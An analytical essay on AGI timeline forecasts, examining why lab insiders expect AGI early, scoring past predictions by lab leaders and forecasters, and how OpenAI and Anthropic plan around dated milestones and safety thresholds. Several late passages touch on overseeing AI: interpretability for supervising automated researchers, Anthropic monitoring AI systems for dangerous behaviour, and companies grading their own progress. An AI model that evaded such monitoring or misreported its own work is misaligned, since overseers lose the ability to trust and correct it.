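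But selection doesn't always favour people who expect AGI early. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and thinks it will probably be a catastrophe may refuse to work at a lab, or quit. High pay also attracts people who have no strong views about AGI. As labs have grown from small research groups into large employers, selection has probably weakened.

Nobody seems to have asked new employees when they expect AGI and then asked them again later, so it is unknown how much of the gap selection explains. If selection is the main cause, employees should already give early dates when they join and change them little afterwards.

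### Friends who read each other's drafts

Interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that self-improving AI is a normal topic at labs but an embarrassing one at universities. A professor who privately expects AGI by 2030 therefore has a reason to keep quiet. Social pressure may make predicted dates too early inside labs and too late outside them.

The influence extends beyond the labs. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments on her response to METR. Four days later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues published their own forecasts for 2027, with METR's assessment as the largest single influence. The two pieces came from people who had discussed the same evidence with each other, though readers might have counted them as independent opinions.

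Agreement among people at the labs is weaker evidence than their number suggests. If *n* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation among people at the labs, but it is probably high because they read the same papers and use the same models.

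People in these circles still disagree enough over the details to suggest that they aren't only repeating what their friends believe. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, shortened his timeline a lot because of METR's assessment but became only moderately more confident that full automation would lead to an explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that a doubled pace ruled out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that those bottlenecks could still appear later. Thomas Kwa of METR published a model of what the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output means for its researchers, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with it.

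Social influence would be easiest to see among staff without technical access. A recruiter who has never used an unreleased model but gives the same date for AGI as the lab's researchers probably got it from them. Deferring to the researchers would be reasonable, since they may know best, but the recruiter's date would not be additional evidence.

### Is it marketing?

AGI forecasts could serve as marketing even if the people making them are sincere. Frontier labs need enormous sums for chips and data centres before they know whether the investment will pay off. An investor who thinks AI will do most of the world's office work within three years will pay far more for a share than one who thinks it will be a useful kind of software. Early dates also help a lab hire people who could work anywhere, and help its chief executive get a hearing from presidents. Even warnings of disaster advertise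 how powerful the product is. Founders who sincerely expect AGI soon will raise more money than founders who don't, so over time believers will come to lead the industry, whether or not they are right.

People inside the labs lose little if their forecasts are wrong. Most leaders give no probability, and they can redefine AGI when the date arrives. Employees hold equity that becomes more valuable if investors believe the forecasts. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. At Anthropic, Claude graded how much of the research Claude does, and the company removed most of the best evidence from the one outside check. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In an amended filing on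 November 10, it said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

The usual reply is that lab leaders say the same things in private, and that some of their public statements hurt their business. Anthropic's August risk report offers a rare chance to compare public and private statements. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

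Anthropic's public version was the less bold of the two, which is good evidence against the charge that the company was simply exaggerating to impress investors, but not against the idea that interests influence what companies publish. A factor of two was also a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July. Anthropic may have had reasons to sound cautious in August and bold in November.

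The redactions are also hard to explain as marketing. METR found the redacted evidence more informative than what it could publish, so a company that only wanted to look impressive would have released more of it. Anthropic preferred to protect its lead over rivals, which is also a commercial motive but gives it no reason to exaggerate.

Offers to slow down are weaker evidence of sincerity. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Investors who paid for rapid growth would not like that. But Anthropic gives up nothing until the others agree, and it explains at length why they might not, since training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took more of a risk, because many of them presumably hold shares in the companies whose work they want governments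 to be able to slow.

Marketing explains some statements much better than others. Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" just as OpenAI was launching a product. Musk has pushed back his nearest date a year at a time, with little sign of a method. Legg has kept the same forecast whether or not his employer needed money. Leaders' interests probably explain much about when and how vividly they talk about AGI, but less about whether they believe in it.

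Sceptics have interests too. Sutskever and LeCun both run companies built on the idea that current methods are not enough, so later dates suit them. If self-interest explains early and late forecasts equally well, it isn't a reason to believe one over the other.

### How to tell the explanations apart

All four explanations could be true of one person. A student reads about short timelines and applies to a lab because of them. Her new colleagues agree with her, the unreleased models impress her, and her shares make it unpleasant to consider that she might be wrong. The evidence is ambiguous even inside Anthropic, so her earlier beliefs strongly affect what she concludes from it.

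Sharing the labs' internal evidence would not remove the disagreement, even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Suppose a lab's internal data are three times as likely if AI research will be automated by the end of 2028 as if it won't. An employee who had put the chance of automation by then at 50% should move to 75%, while an outsider who had put it at 10% should move only to 25%. They would still be 50 percentage points apart, though neither is being stubborn or biased.

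Comparing groups of people would say more. Each column below gives the result to expect if that explanation were the only one at work:

| Group | Information | Selection | Colleagues | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New staff in their first week | Later dates than colleagues | Already early | Later dates than colleagues | Early if they hold equity |
| Staff with no equity | Early | Early | Early | Later |
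| Former staff | Early until their knowledge is out of date | Still early | Closer to their new colleagues | Later once they have sold |
| Outsiders with inside access | Move towards staff | No change | Move if they work among staff | No change |

The evidence on former staff is mixed. Kokotajlo and Christiano left OpenAI and still expect very rapid progress, so people can expect AGI early without currently working at a lab. But both stayed among people who think about AI risk, so we can't tell from their cases whether selection or the influence of friends explains their views. Sutskever also left OpenAI, but he expects AGI later than they do. There seem to be no figures for staff without equity.

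Anthropic could help fill that gap. It has begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. METR could ask its team members when they expect AGI, before they start and every three months afterwards, and Anthropic could ask employees hired at the same time. If both groups' forecasts shifted equally, equity would be an unlikely cause of the shift. But METR's staff already worked on AI risk. A few of LEAP's superforecasters would make a better test, because their forecasts have much further to move.

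## How past predictions have turned out

One way to choose between lab insiders and outside forecasters is to check who has been right so far. Hardly any of the dates forecast for AGI have passed, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of settled forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. But people have also made smaller predictions, such as how much code AI would write and how well it would do on tests, and the dates for many of those have passed.

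A fair score needs the wording of the prediction, the date someone made it, the date it was due, what happened and how far off it was. Where the wording allows a range of due dates, the latest one counts. Here are three well-known predictions by lab leaders, scored by that rule:

| Who | Prediction | Made | Due | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Claude's share at Anthropic passed 90% between May and September 2026 | 8 to 12 months too early |
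| Musk | AI smarter than any single human | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | Still untrue in September 2026 | At least 9 months too early |
| Altman | AI agents might "join the workforce" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | True of programming, hardly true elsewhere | Small for programming, unclear for the rest |

### Ninety percent of whose code?

In an interview on March 10, 2025, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei predicted when AI would be writing 90% of the code: "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that within twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. This section scores only the 90% prediction, because a claim that something "may" happen can't really be proved wrong.

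He didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant everybody's, he was badly wrong. Fortune (2026) put AI's share at about 30% of code at Microsoft in April 2025 and 29% of Python functions from American programmers on GitHub. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction as a claim about all code, and Claude gave it an F.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took the more charitable view that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood estimated at the time that AI wrote about half of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, and probably closer to 90% if one also counted scripts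 that are run once and thrown away. Amodei was therefore roughly on time by the loosest definition, but few of his listeners would have had throwaway scripts in mind.

The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude kept rising. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on the company's coding tool Claude Code, said it was "pretty much 100%" across the company, while Fortune reported a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%. The Decoder reported that in May Anthropic put the share of merged code at more than 80%, and that its leadership thought the total was above 90% if scripts and experimental code were included. For September, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gave more than 90% of code contributions, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). If "contributions" means about the same as merged code, Anthropic reached the predicted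 level 14 to 18 months after the prediction, rather than three to six.

Redwood had guessed 9 to 15 months. Redwood was criticising Amodei for optimism, and it may have been slightly too optimistic itself.

A 90% share is also less of a milestone than it sounds, because AI can reach it while engineers write as much code by hand as before. This happens if total output rises tenfold and AI writes all the additional code. According to the filing, the average volume of code per engineer at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

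### Musk and Altman on 2025

Musk more or less conceded that his prediction was wrong, since by the end of 2025 he was predicting AGI for 2026. Even in programming, one of AI's strongest areas, many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code in late 2025 was still worse than their colleagues'. In September 2026, GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks. AI already beat nearly everyone at competition mathematics in 2025, but Musk's phrase "any single human" also includes the best person in every other subject.

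Altman's prediction that agents "might" join the workforce in 2025 is harder to grade. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, counts it as a miss, which seems too harsh. The agents that companies advertised as personal assistants did struggle to find users that year, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But people were using Claude Code for work. By September 2025 its revenue was running at more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The word "might" also meant that Altman could have defended his prediction whatever happened.

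### *AI 2027* against the real 2025

In that article, Lifland and Kokotajlo mainly graded *AI 2027*, their own scenario. For each number the scenario gave for 2025, they calculated how fast actual progress had been relative to the scenario. A score of 100% means that progress kept pace with the scenario, and 50% means that it was half as fast. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, and they settled on roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, but they trusted that method less. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their overall estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis.

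The results behind the average varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted.

One grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it published, because the published curve contained an error. The 0.66 is the fairer score for what the group told the public, while the 1.04 is more useful for judging its reasoning.

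Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and they were sometimes generous with those that had no numbers. *AI 2027* described coding agents that took instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. They didn't think this had become especially common, but they counted the spirit of the prediction as correct because agents had become more autonomous.

In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so both ranges are probably too early unless AI speeds up research a good deal. When they accounted for both the slower growth and AI's help, their February range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

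But Lifland's own forecast at the time was much later than the story. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview, he recalled that his median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, while the story had AI close to automating coding in early 2027. At a constant pace, a 2030 date would imply progress at about a third of the story's speed. Progress so far has run at about two-thirds of the story's speed, which is slower than the scenario but faster than its co-author's private forecast implied.

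### How much a miss should count

*AI 2027* is a story and has no probability attached to each event. When a forecaster does give a probability, the usual way to grade it is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

Suppose a lab leader gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the year, a sceptic gives it 10%, and it doesn't arrive. The leader scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 and the sceptic scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, where lower is better. If the milestone had arrived, the leader would still have scored 0.25, but the sceptic would have scored (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Over a long series of such forecasts, the sceptic does better only if fewer than 30% of the milestones arrive on time, and one miss can't show whether the true rate is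 that low.

One miss is still some evidence for the sceptic. A miss happens 50% of the time if the leader's probability is right and 90% of the time if the sceptic's is. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should therefore be 64% confident in the sceptic after one miss, and 95% confident after five such misses in a row on unrelated milestones.

Amodei gave no probability for his prediction about code, but Redwood Research thought his wording implied roughly a 65% chance within six months. That would give him a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50% but much better than the 0.9 or so for saying 95%.

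### The milestones that came early

Cautious forecasters' predictions are easier to check than lab leaders', because forecasting contests set the questions in advance and require numerical answers. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters again predicted scores that were too low, and AI experts predicted even lower ones. Steinhardt's own forecasts for that year were more accurate. The results for MATH and for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell fairly near the middle of his predictions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles.

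The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a larger test of the same kind. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who made their forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

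| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, these give average Brier scores (lower is better) of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. That comparison is unfair to both groups because all four events happened, and low probabilities improve a forecaster's score only when events don't happen. The four outcomes also aren't independent, because the same burst of progress in language models drove all of them. Still, events given a 2.3% chance should happen only about once in 43 times, and this forecast concerned the most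 famous mathematics competition in the world.

The superforecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to capture about thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. The experts were even more optimistic on both questions. In this tournament, the experts tended to expect faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

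AI researchers have greatly overestimated how long AI would take to reach at least one milestone in mathematics. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, about seventeen times the 21 months it took. Amodei underestimated how long his milestone for code would take, by a factor of between two and three.

Researchers' longer forecasts can't be checked yet, but they have changed a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. People ought to change their forecasts when they learn something, so a revision alone doesn't show that the earlier forecast was a mistake. But if forecasters are using all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which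 way they will revise next. When the dates keep moving earlier, the previous forecasts were probably too late.

Coding is a partial exception. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. The same respondents expected AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did, which gives some reason to doubt that benchmark scores are a good guide to usefulness.

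Predictions from simple trends have sometimes been too slow as well. In late 2025 Redwood Research argued against very early dates for powerful AI partly by extending METR's trend, which implied that by the end of 2026 models would complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours in the spring, so the trend was more than half a year behind. Extending trends may still be more accurate than most people's judgement, since individual forecasters in the tournament couldn't beat a formula that did only that.

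### Do insiders err early and outsiders late?

The three lab leaders' predictions were all for 2025, and two were clearly too early. Even if all three had been too early, that would happen by chance one time in eight if early and late errors were equally likely. Musk has missed his dates and then moved them, which is a reason to be wary of his in particular, but three predictions are too few to support a general rule about people who run AI labs.

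The evidence that outside forecasters underestimate AI is stronger, because it comes from hundreds of people who answered questions fixed in advance. But it mostly concerns test scores and mathematics. Outsiders and the labs disagree mostly about when AI will be able to do whole jobs, and nobody has yet been able to check whether the outsiders' forecasts for that are also too late.

The accuracy of a prediction may depend less on where the forecaster works than on how bold the prediction is. *AI 2027* came from outside the labs and predicted faster progress than has occurred. Of the five settled predictions on AI Forecast Ledger, the only correct one also came from an outsider, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He bet Paul Christiano that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's model did so in July 2025, solving five of the six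 problems perfectly.

This pattern would also be likely even if both sides forecast equally well, because their forecasts come due at different times. A prediction of AGI by 2025 can already be judged too early, but a prediction of AGI in 2050 can't be judged too early until 2050. Before then, it can only be proved wrong if AGI arrives sooner. So in 2026, the visible mistakes about AGI will tend to be bold forecasters' predictions that were too early, and any visible mistakes by cautious forecasters will be predictions that were too late. Measuring bias fairly would require collecting forecasts with the same due date and waiting until that date to score them all.

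The predictions that people remember aren't a random sample either. AI Forecast Ledger picks "the loudest public predictions", so we can infer very little about ordinary forecasts from its success rate of one in five. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton was predicting how well AI would read scans, which a headcount doesn't measure. He also advised people to stop training radiologists, which was bad advice whether or not his prediction was right.

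Forecasters also choose which of their predictions to bring up. In the interview where he made the prediction about code, Amodei recalled that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to be earning billions of dollars and helping people program within five years. That was a bold prediction in 2019, and it came true. But he was recalling it after the fact, and the audience couldn't know how many of the group's other predictions from that year had failed.

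Accuracy on short-term questions might not show whose AGI forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the forecasters who did better on the settled questions did not share a consistent view of the long-term risks. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

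## How labs plan around dated milestones

A company that expects AI to do research within a few years has to order chips and power years ahead, choose which research to fund, and decide what to tell governments and investors, all long before anyone can check whether it is right. OpenAI has set two public targets. Anthropic gave the US government a forecast, and later told investors that it had met one of its own safety thresholds because of what it expected to happen next.

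### OpenAI's two goals

In an October 28, 2025 livestream about OpenAI's new corporate structure, Altman and Pachocki announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true" automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman wrote that the company "may totally fail" at this. Pachocki also said the dates could be quite wrong but added, according to Redwood Research's transcript, "This is currently how we plan and organize." Neither gave a probability, so if OpenAI missed the dates, outsiders would learn little about how well it forecasts.

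The goals were vague at first. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described the intern as a research assistant and the 2028 system as one that would take a research project from start to finish. By March 2026 the intern had a more usable definition, as a system that would handle tasks that take a person a few days, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). The 2028 system would be made of many agents, and Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

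The goal also changed OpenAI's research priorities. Heaven reported that the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years, bringing together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Interpretability is presumably included because people could not supervise a data centre full of automated researchers by reading everything they write.

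OpenAI had to arrange the computing power much earlier. Altman wanted the intern to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. When he announced the goals, OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over the years. He was comfortable with that because he expected the models and revenue to grow fast. He also hoped to build a "factory" that could add a gigawatt a week, enough to match the 30-gigawatt commitment in about seven months, but he wanted more confidence in future models first. The forecast therefore justifies spending that makes the milestone easier to reach, but OpenAI will still owe much of the money if the models disappoint.

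OpenAI has been much less specific about staff. It expects people to supervise the 2028 system, but hasn't attached a headcount to either goal.

The two deadlines are eighteen months apart, and the second goal is far harder. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every 3.5 months. At that rate, if AI could complete three-day tasks in September 2026, it could complete tasks of about 106 working days, or five months, by March 2028. Research projects are about that long, so the date is at least consistent with the trend. But the trend is for well-specified tasks, and a researcher also has to decide which projects are worth five months of work.

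### The evidence for the intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal, the intern, which it defined as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, the best-known figure in the post. Assuming an eight-hour workday, that is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, equivalent to one agent running around the clock for every researcher. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. Kahn described the figure as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured how long agents ran, regardless of whether their ideas were good.

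The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth were using more than $7,000 a day. Over a 250-day working year, those rates would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

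These figures show that OpenAI's staff find agents useful, or at least that the company is willing to let them use a lot of AI, but not that an agent can do an intern's job. To assess that, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

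If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. Some interventions may have been trivial, and human interns ask questions too. The six-month average also includes models older than the ones OpenAI had in September. Still, four to eight hours is at most one working day, while the definition of the intern includes tasks that take a few days.

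The classifier's results also leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. This probably makes agents look better than they are, because unclear outcomes are likely to be more common in messy research than in fixing a bug. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and few keep giving an agent work it always gets wrong.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text the agents produced. This is only weak evidence for OpenAI's claim that people still set the priorities, since cancelling a project takes far less text than building one.

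Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. This is the least formal evidence, but it may be the most convincing, because researchers are unlikely to have stopped asking colleagues for help just to improve a metric.

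### Who decides whether a goal has been met?

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and graded itself. It also pointed out that the definition leaves much to people, since it describes well-defined tasks that last days rather than months, with a human in charge.

The "few days" standard was public by March, so OpenAI didn't invent the definition at the last moment. But Heaven's article described an "autonomous" research intern, while the September definition has the intern working "under human direction" and leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The first change may matter less than it seems, because interns usually work on tasks that others assign.

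A bigger problem is that OpenAI never set a pass mark. The definition doesn't specify what share of the multi-day tasks the system must finish, how often a person may step in, or how good the results must be. A system that completed one three-day task in ten could arguably qualify. OpenAI's claim is probably true in this weak sense, but it is hard to see what result in September would have forced the company to announce a failure.

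OpenAI admits that its measurements are preliminary and that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as the measurements do. It doesn't estimate how much faster research has become, the figure that would matter most for forecasting the March 2028 milestone. Anthropic has at least let METR study that question from inside the company.

### Anthropic's forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House's science office on a national plan for AI, forecasting that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI's March 2028 date, by contrast, is a target, which the company could miss because it had a bad year or chose to slow down. If powerful AI doesn't exist by mid-2027, Anthropic will have been wrong, or at least unlucky, and will have given the government advice based on that forecast.

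Anthropic worded its forecasts with varying confidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that the company used the phrase "we expect" in its blog post about the submission, but in the submission itself wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post cited Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, but in that essay he had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In the submission, Anthropic also predicted without qualification that someone would build powerful AI during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt interpreted that as a probability of perhaps 80%.

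As far as Greenblatt knew in late 2025, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official AGI forecast. Amodei and Clark were the only people there he knew of who expected powerful AI that soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

### Greenblatt's checkpoints

Greenblatt wanted to test the forecast before its deadline, but Anthropic had published almost no predictions for the months in between, so he worked out what the forecast implied for them. He started with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which something like powerful AI arrives in September 2027. Anthropic's forecast put it about six months earlier, and he judged that real progress was already four months behind the scenario. For the forecast to hold, the scenario's remaining 27 months of progress had to happen in 17.

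He gave Anthropic until the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". If AI clearly can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by then, the forecast will have failed.

The table compares his checkpoints with the nearest available evidence. The speed-ups are for research engineers, and 3x means that AI helps them as much as working three times as fast would.

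| Date | What Anthropic's forecast seemed to require | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x, and AI usually completes day-long tasks | 1.6x to 1.75x, and tasks of about five hours (Greenblatt, April) |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x, and two-week tasks | 2.33x to 2.66x at Anthropic (METR, second quarter) |
| September 2026 | About 5x, and tasks of many months | About 3.7x at Anthropic (calculated below) |
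| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Almost certainly missed |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

AI came close to the March checkpoint. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that at the start of April the speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic was 1.6x and the task length for Anthropic's best internal model was about five hours. The five hours is for an engineer who already knows the code, while the checkpoint assumed one who doesn't. An engineer new to the code would need longer for the same task, so AI may have reached the day-long standard. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Greenblatt raised his estimate for research engineering to about 1.75x.

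The September figure comes from the 1.7x speed-up in progress that the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic. In Greenblatt's rough model of research, with computing power for experiments held fixed, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast to produce that speed-up. That multiple is between the June and September checkpoints, which would put Anthropic a few months behind its own forecast. But if AI had sped up progress by only 1.2x, near the low end of what METR's estimate allows, staff would have to work only about 1.6 times as fast, which is below even the March checkpoint.

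The calculation also covers all research work. The speed-up for engineering alone was probably higher, since engineering is what AI helps with most.

AI was ahead of Greenblatt's timeline on easily checked software. He had expected it to complete huge projects of this kind, such as rewriting a compiler, around October or November 2026. By spring, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt also tried AI on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. It did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. He had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long on easily checked software as on METR's test, but the factor seemed to be about twenty. In the same article, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit under 30%.

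The December checkpoint looks like a clear miss. In the summer, OpenAI's agents still needed help with many tasks of less than a day, and in August, Claude did none of Anthropic's measured research work entirely by itself. In the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that the model didn't seem close to being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

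In late 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress much faster than existing trends. He also expected the last few skills needed for full automation to be unusually hard to teach, so AI could do nearly all of an engineer's work well before it could do the whole job. He was most sympathetic to the counterargument that AI agents could barely program eighteen months earlier, so there was too little history for a reliable trend.

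That reply looks better now, because Greenblatt underestimated progress in 2026. He expected a speed-up of about 1.75x at the end of the year, but by his own estimate AI reached it in April. Anthropic's forecast will still probably fail, because the December checkpoint was missed and only seven months remain. Even if everything had gone to Anthropic's schedule through June, Greenblatt would have raised his estimate of the forecast's chances from 6% to only about 15%. Still, 6% now seems too low.

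### A threshold that Anthropic met by expecting to

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before.

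Zinner lists three conditions for the second route. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even more acceleration.

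Anthropic changed its description of its own progress within about two weeks. In its original share-sale filing of October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it declared the threshold met, based on its expectations and overall pace, and deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated November 9, Anthropic had concluded, though it was uncertain, that the model itself didn't meet the threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because the system card's is about a single model and the November 10 declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

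Labs have good reason to take expectations into account, because benchmark scores arrive only after a model is finished and so reflect research from months earlier. If AI is speeding up its own development, a rule that requires clear evidence will take effect too late.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't identify the future models it had in mind, or state how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic had also redacted its forecasts from METR's report. Cotra thinks the available evidence already showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If she is right, Anthropic could have cited that evidence, which outsiders could have at least partly examined.

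Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its policy instead includes plans to record all critical AI development work and to use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The company also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

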